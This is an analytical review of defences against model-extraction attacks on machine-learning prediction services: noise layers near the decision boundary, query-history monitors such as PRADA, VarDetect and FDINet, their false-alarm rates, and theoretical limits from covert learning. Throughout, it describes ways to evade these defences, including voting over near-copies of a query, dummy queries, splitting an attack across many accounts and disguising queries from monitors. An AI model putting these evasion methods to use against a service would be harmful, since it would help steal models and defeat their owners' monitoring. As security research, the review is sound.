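Accuracy can fall by less than utility, because models make many of their mistakes near the boundary and flipping a mistake corrects it. If a model correctly classifies 70% of the inputs in the zone, the client receives correct answers for 51% of them after the flips. With 43% of queries in the zone, overall accuracy falls by about 8 points, while utility falls by 20. A model that is nearly always right, even near the boundary, would lose almost 20 points of accuracy.

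The layer never flags a client as an attacker, so it produces no false alarms in the sense used for the monitors. But it applies the countermeasure to every honest query near the boundary, from the client's first query onward.

### More classes and a softer zone

The journal version extends the layer to models with more than two classes, whose boundary is made up of pieces that each separate two classes. When some of a query's neighbours get different labels from the query, the layer takes the most common of these labels as the "counter class", the class on the other side of the nearest boundary. It can check just a sample of the neighbours to save time. The layer then returns either the model's label or the counter class, with the same p as before.

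The client therefore never gets an absurd answer. A photograph of a dog that resembles a fox is labelled dog or fox, never truck. This harms honest clients less, but an attacker can still learn from a false answer which two classes meet at that point. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the noise may concentrate on particular pairs of classes. On a social survey and on Adult relabelled by race, the layer lowered the agreement of neural-network surrogates by 5 to 6 points.

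Another variant removes the sharp edge of the zone. It estimates each query's distance from the boundary and replaces ε in the formula for p with ε × distance/Δ. The layer flips half of the answers on the boundary, and the share falls gradually with distance. With ε at 0.16, the value used in the main test, it flips 36% of answers at distance Δ and 12% at eight times that distance. Zheng and colleagues report up to 4 points of extra protection for logistic regression, with overall utility still above 80%. The choice of ε matters far more in this variant, where it shifted utility by up to 35 points.

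Zheng and colleagues also tested the layer against ActiveThief, an attack that sends ordinary pictures from a public collection, on networks that classify handwritten digits and small colour photographs. The layer lowered agreement by 1.5 points on both networks when ActiveThief chose pictures at random, and by 4 points for the digits and 2.7 for the photographs when it favoured pictures close to the boundary. Utility stayed above 90%, so honest clients may have received false answers to up to one query in ten. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the high input dimension made the layer less effective. They also note that randomly chosen pictures seldom fall in the zone, which would weaken the defence at any dimension.

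### Averaging the noise away

Theory explains why flipped labels do so little harm to some attackers. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) compares model extraction to active learning, in which a learning algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled. The paper proves that random flips alone cannot stop such a learner if every answer's probability of being flipped is below one half.

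The attacker simply repeats each query and takes the majority answer. Let ρ be the highest flip probability for any input, and suppose that an attack needs q queries without noise and fails with probability δ. Against the noisy service, it succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2δ if the attacker multiplies the number of queries by

8/(1 − 2ρ)² × ln(q/δ).

As ρ approaches one half the multiplier grows without limit, but by then the service is useless to its customers as well.

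Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested this on linear classifiers. Attacking a 64-feature classifier trained on images of digits took 900 queries when the service falsified no answers, and would have cost $0.09 at Amazon's prices. According to the formula, the attack would take about 1.8 million queries if the service flipped 40% of its answers (with δ at 0.05). A learning algorithm built for noisy answers needed only 36,546 queries, costing $3.65.

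The layer flips up to 46.5% of answers in the zone, and at that rate the formula gives a multiplier of almost 16,000. The same attack would take about 14 million queries and cost about $1,400. At ε = 0.64, it would take about 228,000 queries and cost $23. But the proof holds only if the layer draws a new random answer each time a query is repeated, and the layer's cache prevents that.

However, the cache recognises only identical inputs. If an attacker changes one feature by a tiny amount, the layer draws a new random answer. The attacker can send a tight cluster of these near-copies, almost all on the same side of the boundary, and take the majority answer. The table gives the number of near-copies needed for the majority to be right 98% of the time.

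| ε | Chance of a true answer (p) | Answers flipped in the zone | Near-copies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.535 | 46.5% | about 840 |
| 0.08 | 0.600 | 40% | about 100 |
| 0.64 | 0.778 | 22% | 11 |
| 1.0 | 0.840 | 16% | 7 |

This undercuts the main claim for the layer, that an attacker cannot locate the boundary within the zone however many queries he sends. The definition of privacy limits only what a pair of answers reveals, not what hundreds reveal together. Zheng and colleagues found that agreement levelled off in their experiments, usually before 5,000 queries, and infer a theoretical upper limit. But their attacker trained his surrogate on the answers as they came, including the false ones, and never tried to correct them by voting. Near-copies of a query are harder to make when a service accepts only valid categories, such as a cap colour from a fixed list, but that would also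 hamper line searches.

The noise can also be removed without voting. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also studied a defence for linear classifiers that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues published in 2014. For each query, the service draws a slightly different classifier from a collection of accurate ones. The classifiers disagree mostly near the boundary, so the noise is concentrated there, as with BDPL. The defence defeated the best active-learning attacks because they place most of their queries close to the boundary, where the answers were wrong about half the time.

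A much simpler attack, almost the same as the one Kalker used against watermark detectors, succeeded. The attacker draws random inputs, all the same distance from the origin, reverses the sign of each input that the model labels −1, and adds them all up. The sum points roughly in the direction of the model's weights, even though some answers near the boundary are wrong.

With up to 10,000 queries ($1 worth), the attacker recovered the weights to within a distance of about 0.1 (both sets of weights scaled to length 1). Two linear classifiers that close give the same label to about 97% of inputs drawn in this way. Reaching an error of 0.001 took around ten million queries. The experiment did not include BDPL, but its cache would not interfere with this attack, because every random input is new. Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude that a service might have to give up accuracy to prevent extraction.

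### Adding noise as the client learns more

Yan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, object that BDPL keeps ε fixed however much a client has already learned. They point out that in BDPL's own experiments, the extraction rate could still approach 90% with many queries. The journal version supports this with an example in which BDPL held agreement to about 90%, compared with 97% without the defence. Agreement of 90% may satisfy a thief who wants a cheap substitute, though probably not one who needs the exact boundary.

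Yan and colleagues attack BDPL by repeating queries. Equation-solving needs n + 1 queries for a model with n features. The attacker sends each query r times and averages the answers, starting with r = 2 and doubling it until the averages are precise enough. On four datasets with 5 to 112 features, the surrogates agreed with victims behind BDPL more than 80% of the time, close to the result without any defence.

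Yan and colleagues' result is weak evidence against the layer as its designers described it. They do not mention the cache, which would return the same answer to all r copies of a query and make averaging pointless. They also set ε to 1.0, at which the layer flips only 16% of answers in the zone, compared with 46.5% in the main experiments of Zheng and colleagues. Averaging flipped labels recovers only a label, and they do not explain how n + 1 labels determine n + 1 exact coefficients. Their broader point still holds, because near-copies of a query would achieve what the exact copies were meant to achieve.

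Their remedy combines falsified answers with a monitor that estimates how much of the training data's information has leaked to a client. For each new query, the monitor computes the correlation between the query (together with its answer) and every training record, weights the result by the information those records hold, and subtracts the overlap with what earlier queries revealed. The running total is the leakage L.

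The service sets ε afresh for each query, according to the leakage so far:

εᵢ = √(k(Lₜ − Lᵢ)), with k = 9ε²/(4Lₜ³).

Lᵢ is the leakage before query i, Lₜ is the most the owner will tolerate, and ε is the total privacy budget. The constant k makes the area under the curve from 0 to Lₜ equal to ε. The curve falls slowly at first, then more and more steeply. In an example by Yan and colleagues, with Lₜ at 10 and a total budget of 20/3, the first query gets an ε of 1. With that value, BDPL flips 16% of a new client's answers in the zone. The share rises to 21% when half the tolerated leakage has occurred, 30% at nine-tenths, and 50% at the limit, where answers in the zone are completely random.

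In their experiments, this kept the extracted models' accuracy between 50% and 60%, where guessing between two equally common classes would achieve 50%. The service's own accuracy after 20,000 queries ranged from about 84% to 96%, depending on the budget and the amount of leakage the owner allowed.

Yan and colleagues also compared their monitor with the information-gain and coverage approach of Kesarwani and colleagues, using a logistic regression for spam. When they sent each query 17 times, the surrogate reached 70% agreement. The new monitor estimated the extraction at 61%, and the older one at 29%. At 36 copies per query, agreement was 90% and the estimates were 82% and 60%. The new monitor reacted earlier, but its estimates were still too low.

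These tests included attackers but no separate honest clients with their own query histories. Leakage rises when queries resemble the training data, so an honest client that sent enough queries would reach a high reading, as with the information-gain monitor. Its answers near the boundary would get worse the longer it remained a customer. An attacker could open a new account and start again at 16%, unless the service pooled the leakage of all its clients. Pooling would let one honest client's queries worsen the answers given to another. Yan and colleagues suggest that their monitor could handle collusion but leave the problem to future work, and they concede that their defence slows extraction without ruling it out.

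## False alarms among honest clients

The claim that watermark-style detectors raise many false alarms goes back to a single sentence in a review of earlier defences by Juuti and colleagues. They write that the false-alarm rate of the margin monitor of Quiring and colleagues and the extraction-status monitors of Kesarwani and colleagues "is not evaluated and might be high", because an honest client can explore large areas of the input space. Juuti and colleagues report no experiment with either defence.

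Two years later, Yan and colleagues cited this guess as a finding. They say Juuti and colleagues showed that watermark schemes "have a high false alarm rate" and proved such defences ineffective, but Juuti and colleagues measured neither the false alarm rate nor the defences' effectiveness.

The original sentence was only half right. It was accurate about the extraction-status monitors, which Kesarwani and colleagues tested only on attackers. But Quiring and colleagues did run a small test on honest clients, and the ratio they measured stayed under the alarm threshold (0.2 against 0.3), which is evidence against the sentence.

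The worry about false alarms is still reasonable, and the cover-query experiment by Quiring and colleagues gives it some support. On the Wine Quality data, the monitor eventually raised the alarm even though about 98% of the attacker's queries were random cover. An honest client who explored the input space that widely would probably have come close to the threshold too.

Some honest clients may search for the boundary on purpose. Suppose the lender's model refuses an applicant, and his broker wants to tell him what income would be enough. The quickest way to find out is to repeatedly halve the interval between an income the model refuses and one it accepts, as an attacker does. Any monitor that counts queries near the boundary would flag a broker who did this for every refused applicant. None of the experiments described below includes such a client.

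### How PRADA works

PRADA, the detector that Juuti and colleagues propose instead, makes no use of the decision boundary. It keeps a history for each client and measures how far each new query lies from the client's earlier ones. When the model assigns a query x to class c, PRADA computes

d_min(x) = the smallest distance ‖x − y‖ to any stored query y of class c.

For images, this is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels. PRADA adds the result to a list D. It stores x itself only if d_min(x) exceeds the mean of the distances in the stored set minus one standard deviation. This saves memory when many queries are nearly alike.

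Once D holds more than 100 distances, PRADA drops those more than three standard deviations from the mean and tests whether the rest follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. It uses the Shapiro-Wilk statistic,

W = (Σ aᵢ d₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (dᵢ − d̄)²,

where d₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, d̄ is the mean and the aᵢ are constants derived from what a normal sample would look like. W is close to 1 when the distances fit the bell curve and falls as they depart from it. PRADA raises the alarm when W drops below a threshold δ, so a higher δ makes it stricter. It repeats the test at every new query.

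Juuti and colleagues expect the distances between honest queries to be almost normally distributed, because distances between random points in a bounded space are. An attacker who generates inputs tends to space them evenly. In an attack by Papernot and colleagues, for example, the attacker shifts every pixel of a known image up or down by 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1), in whichever direction most confuses the current surrogate. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, the new image is √(784 × 0.1²) = 2.8 away from the old one, provided no pixel hits the end of its range. A long run of such queries produces a spike at 2.8 in the distribution of distances, which lowers W.

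### What Juuti and colleagues measured

To measure false alarms, Juuti and colleagues simulated 30 honest clients who sent 6,000 images each. Half queried a model trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and half queried a model trained on GTSRB, a dataset of German road signs. In each group, five clients sent images from the model's own dataset, five sent images from a similar one (US postal digits or Belgian road signs) and five sent random noise. They split each client's queries into 120 batches of 50 and counted each batch with at least one alert as one false alarm.

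| Model | Threshold δ | False alarms per batch | Queries until detection: line search | Papernot's attack | T-RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.95 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 140 |
| Digits | 0.96 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 |
| Road signs | 0.87 | 0.0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed |
| Road signs | 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | missed |
| Road signs | 0.94 | 0.1%, without image sequences | 5,020 | 430 | 440 |

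Juuti and colleagues designed the T-RND attack themselves. Its altered images lie far from the originals, at distances that happen to fit the bell curve of distances between ordinary road-sign pictures.

The last row of road-sign results leaves out one kind of honest traffic. That is why the false-alarm rate seems to fall from 0.6% to 0.1% as the threshold gets stricter, although a stricter threshold can't reduce false alarms on the same traffic. Juuti and colleagues had also simulated a self-driving car that photographs the same sign 30 times as it approaches, using 207 such sequences in shuffled order. Pictures within a sequence lie close together and pictures of different signs lie far apart, so the distances do not form a single bell curve. At a threshold of 0.94, these sequences caused what the researchers call a large number of false positives, but 0.94 was the only one of the three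 road-sign thresholds that caught T-RND.

A car's camera is about the most ordinary client a road-sign model could have. Juuti and colleagues concede that PRADA may not be reliably deployable in every setting. Their headline claim of no false positives holds for attacks that predate their paper, because PRADA caught those at a threshold of 0.87 with no false alarms, even on the sequences.

The test was also easier for PRADA than real traffic would be in other ways. Ten of the 30 honest clients sent random noise, where a method based on distances between random points should do best. The thresholds in the table were chosen using the same honest traffic on which the false-alarm rates were measured, so a rate of zero partly reflects that choice. Even if all 15 digit clients were independent, seeing no alarms among them would be compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with a true rate as high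 as 18% of clients.

### From batches to clients

A rate of 0.1% sounds negligible, but it is a rate per batch of 50 queries. A service that blocks accounts needs to know how many clients it will wrongly flag. If f is the false-alarm rate per batch, and batches are independent, a client who sends k batches sets off at least one alarm with probability

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

A client who sends 6,000 queries sends 120 batches. If the false-alarm rate is 0.1% per batch, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰, or about 11%. At 0.6% per batch, it is about 51%.

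The alarms are probably not independent, because PRADA tests the client's whole history each time. A client whose W is just below the threshold after one batch will probably still be there after the next, so the alarms may be concentrated among fewer clients. The size of the experiment allows a rough check of the 11% figure. The 0.1% rate comes from 15 clients and 1,800 batches, so about two batches raised an alarm. These came from one or two of the 15 clients, or 7% to 13%, a range that includes 11%. Clustering could make a much larger difference for the 0.6% rate.

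The problem is worse because attackers are rare. Suppose one client in 10,000 is an attacker and the monitor always detects the attack. If 11.3% of the 9,999 honest clients also set off an alarm, the service flags about 1,130 of them for every attacker. With a false-alarm rate of 0.6% per batch, it would flag about 5,100. If one client in 100 were an attacker, the 11.3% rate would produce about 11 false alarms for each true one, which investigators might be able to handle.

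If one client in 10,000 is a thief, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of at most 0.01% per client, or less than one false alarm per million batches, to flag no more than one honest client for each thief. Confirming that rate would take about 30,000 honest clients without a single alarm. The largest experiments on honest traffic described here were far smaller.

A service could wait for a second alarm before it acts. If each batch had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, this would cut the share of honest clients it flags from 11% to 0.7%. With PRADA the reduction would probably be much smaller, because the second test reuses the distances that caused the first alarm.

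The service could also lower δ, but this makes it easier for an attacker to avoid detection. Juuti and colleagues estimate that an attacker who knows the threshold could do so by adding three to ten dummy queries for each useful one to restore the bell curve. They calculated the distances these dummies would need but did not produce the images, and several ways of producing them failed, so an attacker may need more queries than estimated.

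### Pooling clients to catch collusion

A thief can avoid dummy queries altogether by opening more accounts. PRADA runs no test until a client has sent more than 100 queries. Juuti and colleagues ran a version of Papernot's attack against the digit model with 1,600 queries, so 16 accounts sending 100 queries each could complete it without being tested.

This possibility underlies an objection by Zheng and colleagues to the coverage monitor of Kesarwani and colleagues and the query-distribution monitor of Juuti and colleagues. The objection is that a service has to pool all its clients' queries and will then raise too many false alarms to keep running.

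The argument's strength depends on what the monitor adds up, and it is convincing for coverage. The part of the input space that a group of clients has explored can only grow as more clients join, so enough honest clients will together pass any threshold. Searching for suspicious small groups helps less than one might hope, because the service is then comparing its threshold with the worst-looking of many possible groups, and some honest group may pass it by chance.

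For the margin monitor, pooling has nearly the opposite effect, because that monitor uses a ratio. Suppose 20% of honest queries and 70% of a thief's queries fall inside the margins. The pooled share reaches 30% only if thieves send a fifth of all queries. A lone thief among thousands of customers would go unnoticed, so the service would miss attacks but raise few false alarms.

PRADA lies in between. Several honest clients may each produce a bell curve with a different centre, and the mixture of these curves need not be a bell curve. An alarm on the pooled queries also doesn't identify which client to block. If the service blocks everyone, as Zheng and colleagues fear, a single alarm makes every honest client a false positive.

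### Honest clients with unfamiliar pictures

*Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) argues that PRADA cannot detect attackers who send ordinary pictures from outside the model's field, such as random photographs from the web. The paper's monitor, VarDetect, compares a client's queries with the victim model's training data.

VarDetect uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, here 32. The owner trains it to place the victim's training images in one region and noisy copies of them in another. The monitor keeps the client's latest 100 queries and computes the maximum mean discrepancy between these (set A) and the training images (set B):

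MMD = ‖ average of φ(a) over A − average of φ(b) over B ‖.

The function φ turns each compressed image into a richer description, so that the monitor can distinguish two sets that have the same average but are distributed differently. The monitor raises an alarm when the discrepancy exceeds a threshold.

Pal and colleagues simulated two kinds of honest client. One sent test images similar to the victim's training data, and the other sent related images from classes left out of its training, such as other types of road sign. To create the second kind, they trained the models on only half of the classes in each of three datasets of clothing, road sign and house number images.

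| Threshold | Honest, familiar classes | Honest, unfamiliar classes | Thief with unrelated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | No alarm | Alarm for clothing and road signs | Alarm on all three datasets |
| 0.5 | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm on all three datasets |
| 1.0 | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm for clothing only |

These results record only whether each kind of client triggered an alarm, so they don't give a false-alarm rate. They do show that the owner has little room to vary the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 separated honest clients from thieves, but 0.25 flagged honest clients on two datasets, and 1.0 missed thieves on two.

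To measure how well VarDetect protects a model, Pal and colleagues set the threshold at 0.25 and, among honest clients, considered only those with familiar classes. On road signs, VarDetect cut the accuracy of a surrogate trained on unrelated pictures from 94% to 7%. The results in the table suggest that a service with this setting might also block a customer who photographs signs missing from the training data.

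The lower threshold helps against attackers who mix malicious queries with innocent ones. At 0.25, VarDetect caught attackers on the clothing data when 15% of their queries were malicious but not when 5% were. Catching attackers at 5% would require an even lower threshold, which would flag more honest clients.

An alarm from VarDetect goes to the provider's security staff, who can inspect the account before anyone blocks it. Pal and colleagues judge runs of queries because alarms on single queries could overwhelm the staff, and because honest users sometimes send odd inputs. If an alarm proves false, the staff can add the client's images to the autoencoder's training data. These steps reduce the harm to each honest client, but staff still have to review over a thousand alarms per thief by the calculation above, even with a false-alarm rate that looked excellent per batch.

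### FDINet and a second test of PRADA

*FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives actual percentages. Its detector, FDINet, also compares queries with the training data, but uses the victim model's internal outputs to do so. For each class, the owner selects between 20 and 100 training images, called anchors, that the model classifies with high confidence. For each query, FDINet takes the outputs of five of the model's layers and measures their distance from those of each anchor in the predicted class. With 100 anchors, this gives 500 distances. A small classifier uses these distances to classify the query as resembling either training data or an attack, and FDINet averages the results over a batch of queries.

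Yao and colleagues set FDINet's alarm threshold three standard deviations above the average score of honest validation data. If scores followed a bell curve, this rule would flag about 0.13% of honest batches. On CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles, FDINet flagged between 1.7% and 4.1% of honest batches of 50 queries. At these rates, if batches are independent, 87% to 99% of honest clients would trigger at least one alarm over 6,000 queries. On the other three datasets (road signs, faces and skin lesions), FDINet flagged at most 0.3% of honest batches.

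With batches of 500 queries, FDINet raised no false alarms on any dataset. This improvement is plausible, because averaging over more queries makes the score steadier. However, all the rates for batches of 500 are whole percentages, which suggests that each test used about 100 batches. Zero alarms in 100 batches is compatible with a true rate of 3% per batch, and at that rate FDINet would flag about three in ten honest clients over 6,000 queries (12 batches) each.

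Yao and colleagues also tested PRADA and SEAT, a 2021 detector that looks for queries unusually similar to one another. The table shows their results for batches of 500. Knockoff, like ActiveThief, sends natural pictures from another collection.

| Dataset | PRADA: honest batches flagged | PRADA: Knockoff batches caught | PRADA: ActiveThief batches caught | SEAT: honest batches flagged | FDINet: honest batches flagged |
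|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 36% | 28% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Road signs | 9% | 0% | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| Faces | 6% | 3% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Skin lesions | 1% | 28% | 26% | 2% | 0% |

On road signs and faces, PRADA flagged honest clients more often than it flagged these attackers. It did far better against attackers who alter images step by step, flagging at least 97% of their batches on every dataset. But even at its lowest false-alarm rate, 1% per batch of 500 queries, an honest client has an 11% chance of at least one false alarm over 6,000 queries. At a 9% rate, the chance is 68%.

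These rates are higher than those Juuti and colleagues reported. On road signs, Juuti and colleagues' 0.1% per batch of 50 corresponds to about 1% per batch of 500, whereas Yao and colleagues found 9% at a slightly more lenient threshold (0.93). Part of the gap may arise because Juuti and colleagues averaged over three kinds of honest client, two of which sent noise or Belgian signs and caused no false alarms even at high thresholds. Yao and colleagues report tuning PRADA's threshold for a low false-alarm rate on validation data, so the 36% on CIFAR10 suggests that a threshold chosen on one sample of honest traffic can fail on another. The 36% may be unreliable, because their results list it beside five of the six attacks and 0% beside the sixth, although the honest traffic should be the same for all six.

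In the reported results for batches of 50, PRADA flagged no clients, honest or otherwise. This is expected because PRADA waits until it has more than 100 distances, so the result is not evidence of its accuracy or inaccuracy.

Yao and colleagues adapted the information-gain approach of Kesarwani and colleagues to neural networks by having the monitor train a proxy model on each client's queries. Honest clients received high extraction scores, while attackers who sent synthetic images received very low ones. They conclude that the method may produce considerable false alarms, and their results are stronger evidence for the old charge of false alarms than those who first made it had.

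FDINet's good results depend on which clients count as honest. Its classifier learned to recognise attacks from an auxiliary set of images. For photographs, road signs and skin lesions, this set was a separate part of the same collection that the Knockoff and ActiveThief attackers drew on, while the honest queries came from the victim's own dataset. For skin lesions, the detector in effect learned to tell one collection of images from another. It would probably flag an honest clinic whose camera produced images like those in the attackers' collection.

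FDINet's method for finding colluding accounts has the same problem. It runs a statistical test on the distances of two clients and treats them as colluding if it finds no significant difference. Two honest clinics with similar patients and equipment would also show no significant difference, so the test makes sense only for accounts the service already has good reason to suspect.

### When a thief's queries look honest

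Better engineering can lower false-alarm rates, but only as far as attackers and honest clients behave differently. Let P be the probability distribution of an honest client's whole query history, and Q that of an attacker's. For any rule that decides when to raise an alarm,

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(P, Q),

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of histories. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. If it is 0.2, a monitor that catches 90% of attackers must flag at least 70% of honest clients. If it is 0, the monitor catches attackers exactly as often as it flags honest clients, and might as well draw lots.

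Long histories help the defender because small differences between honest clients and attackers add up. If their single queries differ by a total variation distance of t, and queries are independent, histories of n queries can differ by as much as n × t. An attacker can respond by choosing inputs that resemble honest ones more closely, or by sending fewer queries from each account.

FDINet's results fit this pattern. With batches of 50 on CIFAR10, it detected every batch from one attack that used synthetic images, but only about 80% of the batches from Knockoff and ActiveThief. Yao and colleagues attribute the lower rate to partial overlap between the attackers' image collection and CIFAR10.

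Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same thing with text in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*. They used batches of benign queries to calibrate PRADA, SEAT and a monitor based on maximum mean discrepancy, then tested all three on new benign batches and on attacks. SEAT and the discrepancy monitor detected an attack that generates its questions from templates and follow-ups, but an attack that took its questions from a fixed pool of user conversations and public test questions remained largely indistinguishable from benign traffic.

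In *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda et al. bound this trade-off for a related problem, deriving upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of monitors that look for similar queries. The attackers they consider want to find an input that fools the model rather than copy it, so the limits do not carry over directly to model extraction.

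### Hiding an extraction attack behind random queries

Copying a particular model might still require unusual queries. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023; preprint 2022) examines whether a clever enough monitor could spot such queries, however well the attacker disguised them. It defines an observational defence as one that tries to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries, a definition meant to cover a wide range of existing monitors. Such a defence is sound if it catches attackers and stops them from reconstructing the model, and complete if honest clients can use the model freely, so false alarms count against its completeness.

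Karchmer proves that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, an efficient observational defence cannot be sound if it meets even a basic form of completeness. The result applies to any model that a decision tree of polynomial size can compute (a tree whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features).

The assumption concerns learning parity with noise. Someone holds a secret string of bits and publishes many random strings, each with an extra bit indicating whether the string and the secret both have a one in an odd number of positions. Anyone could find the secret with simple algebra if all the extra bits were correct, but no fast method is known when a random fraction of them is wrong. Karchmer needs the strong, "subexponential" version, in which the problem stays hard even for algorithms allowed considerably more than polynomial time.

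The proof relies on covert learning, which Canetti and Karchmer developed in *Covert Learning* (2021), partly for scientists who outsource drug-design experiments and don't want the laboratory to learn what they are after. In a simple case, a model f outputs whether an input has an odd number of ones in certain secret positions, and an attacker wants the answer for a telltale input q. He picks a random string r and sends two queries, r and r ⊕ q, where ⊕ flips the bits of r wherever q has a one. Each query on its own is perfectly random, but the answers combine to give f(r) ⊕ f(r ⊕ q) = f(q).

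A monitor that compared the two queries would recover q at once. Covert learning therefore uses noise to hide how the queries are related, so that any efficient monitor that found the relation could also solve the parity problem. The attacker can still use the answers because he knows how he built the queries. Karchmer's version needs no access to the monitor's internals and fixes its queries in advance, so it doesn't have to adapt when the monitor reacts.

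It is uncertain how well this attack would work in practice. The theorem describes what happens as models grow, and it does not give the number of queries needed to extract a particular commercial model. The attacker's queries also have to match what honest clients send. Karchmer extends the attack to a class of distributions in which the features vary independently, but only for models that depend on very few features (a number that grows with the logarithm of the total). The result does not directly cover image services, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent. It also does not apply to defences that change the answers.

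*Covert Learning* and its successor do not rule out every monitor, even in theory. Karchmer also gives conditions under which a complete and sound defence would be provably secure. The model must be hard to learn from the answers to typical honest queries, so that the monitor only has to make every client send such queries. Commercial classifiers seldom seem to meet this condition, since their owners usually trained them on ordinary labelled examples. A thief who collects enough honest-looking answers can train a copy the same way, although he may need more answers than he can afford.

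*Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) restates the consequence for model extraction, which is that no efficient defence can stop these attacks by analysing only the distribution of queries. The paper leaves open whether an attacker could evade such defences without assuming that a problem such as learning parity with noise is hard.

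## What high dimension does to a boundary test

Critics also say that boundary defences fail when an input has many features. Juuti and colleagues made this criticism first too, again without an experiment to support it. They write that the monitors of Quiring and colleagues and of Kesarwani and colleagues "require linearly separated prediction classes", and conclude that such monitors do not apply to high-dimensional inputs or to deep neural networks, whose boundaries are highly non-linear.

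The reason they give is slightly wrong. A decision tree can approve applicants only when their incomes are between $30,000 and $60,000, and no single straight line separates those applicants from the rest. The margin monitor needs an explicit list of thresholds, which is a different requirement from separability by a straight line.

The charge also treats dimension and non-linearity as one problem. The simple image watermark detector had 16,384 features and a flat boundary, so its owner can compute the distance from any image x to that boundary as |x·w − η|/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the secret pattern. A large number of features is not an obstacle by itself, but it becomes one when the owner has no formula for the boundary and has to search for it, as Zheng and colleagues' layer does by running the model on 2d neighbours of each query.

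### Running the model 2d times

The table shows the longest this search can take for one query, assuming each run of the model takes one millisecond and the runs happen one after another.

| Input | Features (d) | Extra runs (2d) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms record | 113 | 226 | 0.2 seconds |
| Grey image, 28 by 28 | 784 | 1,568 | 1.6 seconds |
| Colour image, 32 by 32 | 3,072 | 6,144 | 6 seconds |
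| Colour image, 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 301,056 | 5 minutes |

A server can process many neighbours at once, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction in the active-learning experiments. If each prediction cost the provider a hundredth of that, testing one large colour image would cost about 30 cents.

Image models also tend to take longer per prediction. Zheng and colleagues found that a convolutional network, the usual type for images, took about eight times as long as a logistic regression to make a single prediction.

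The test should need far fewer runs on average than the maximum, because it can stop at the first neighbour with a different label. If k of the 2d neighbours have a different label and the layer checks the neighbours in random order, it needs (2d + 1)/(k + 1) runs on average. For the small grey image with k = 10, that is about 143 runs instead of 1,568.

But only queries inside the zone have such neighbours. For a query outside it, the layer must check all 2d neighbours to conclude that the answer needs no noise. If nine queries in ten are outside, the average number of checks is at least nine-tenths of the maximum. Early stopping therefore saves computation mainly on the attacker's queries.

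The layer can also check only a sample of the neighbours, but it will then miss some sensitive queries. A query just inside the zone may have a single neighbour across the boundary, which a sample of 100 out of 1,568 would include about 6% of the time. A query closer to the boundary may have 50 such neighbours, and the same sample would include at least one of them about 96% of the time.

The soft-zone variant takes more computation because it has to estimate a distance for every query. It starts with an initial distance, tests the neighbours, halves or doubles the distance, and repeats. Ten rounds for a small greyscale image take up to 15,680 runs.

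### Boundaries that lie between the axes

Even the full test can miss a boundary very close to the query, because each neighbour differs from the query in only one feature, while the shortest path to the boundary usually changes many features at once.

Suppose the boundary is flat, with weights w, and the query lies at straight-line distance t from it. The model's score at the query is then t‖w‖ in size, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Changing feature i alone by s changes the score by s × wᵢ. The feature with the largest weight reaches the boundary first, after a change of

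s = t × ‖w‖ / max|wᵢ|.

The lender's rule has weights of 1 and −2, so the ratio is √5/2, or about 1.12. The applicant with an income of 28 and a debt of 10 is 0.45 from the boundary at its nearest point and 0.5 from it along the debt axis. The difference hardly matters with two features.

The ratio ranges from 1, when only one feature has any weight, to √d, when all the weights are equally large. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, the maximum is √784, or 28. At that ratio, if the owner sets Δ to 1/8, the test finds only queries within 0.0045 of the boundary. Real weights are uneven, which lowers the ratio and helps the test. The last column below gives the ratio for weights drawn at random from a bell curve.

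| Features (d) | Ratio if all weights are equal | Ratio for random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 113 | 10.6 | about 4 |
| 784 | 28 | about 8 |
| 3,072 | 55 | about 15 |
| 150,528 | 388 | about 84 |

The same calculation explains why the published theorem is exact only for Manhattan distance. Each unit of change in feature i moves the score by |wᵢ|, so the shortest path to a flat boundary, measured by Manhattan distance, changes only the feature with the largest |wᵢ|. The nearest boundary point therefore lies along an axis, and the test checks points along the axes.

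For the same total change, straight-line distance is smaller when the change is spread over many features. Changing each of 784 pixels by 0.01 adds up to 7.84 in Manhattan distance but only 0.28 in straight-line distance. The test never includes such combinations of many tiny changes.

Zheng and colleagues claim in their 2019 paper and its journal version that the test approximates sensitivity "without false negatives", whichever distance the owner uses. Their proof instead supports the claim that the test has no false positives, because a neighbour with a different label shows that the boundary is within Δ. False negatives are still possible under straight-line distance. They are also possible under Manhattan distance if the boundary is curved, because it can then bulge into the space between the neighbours without reaching any of them. A footnote deals with the curved case by assuming that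 Δ is small enough to treat the boundary as flat.

An owner could measure in Manhattan distance, which works against some attackers at any dimension. The Lowd and Meek attack varies one feature at a time. Once the interval between an accepted and a refused value is shorter than Δ, changing that feature by Δ takes the query across the boundary, so one of its neighbours gets a different label. The layer therefore detects this search equally reliably whether the input has two features or 150,528.

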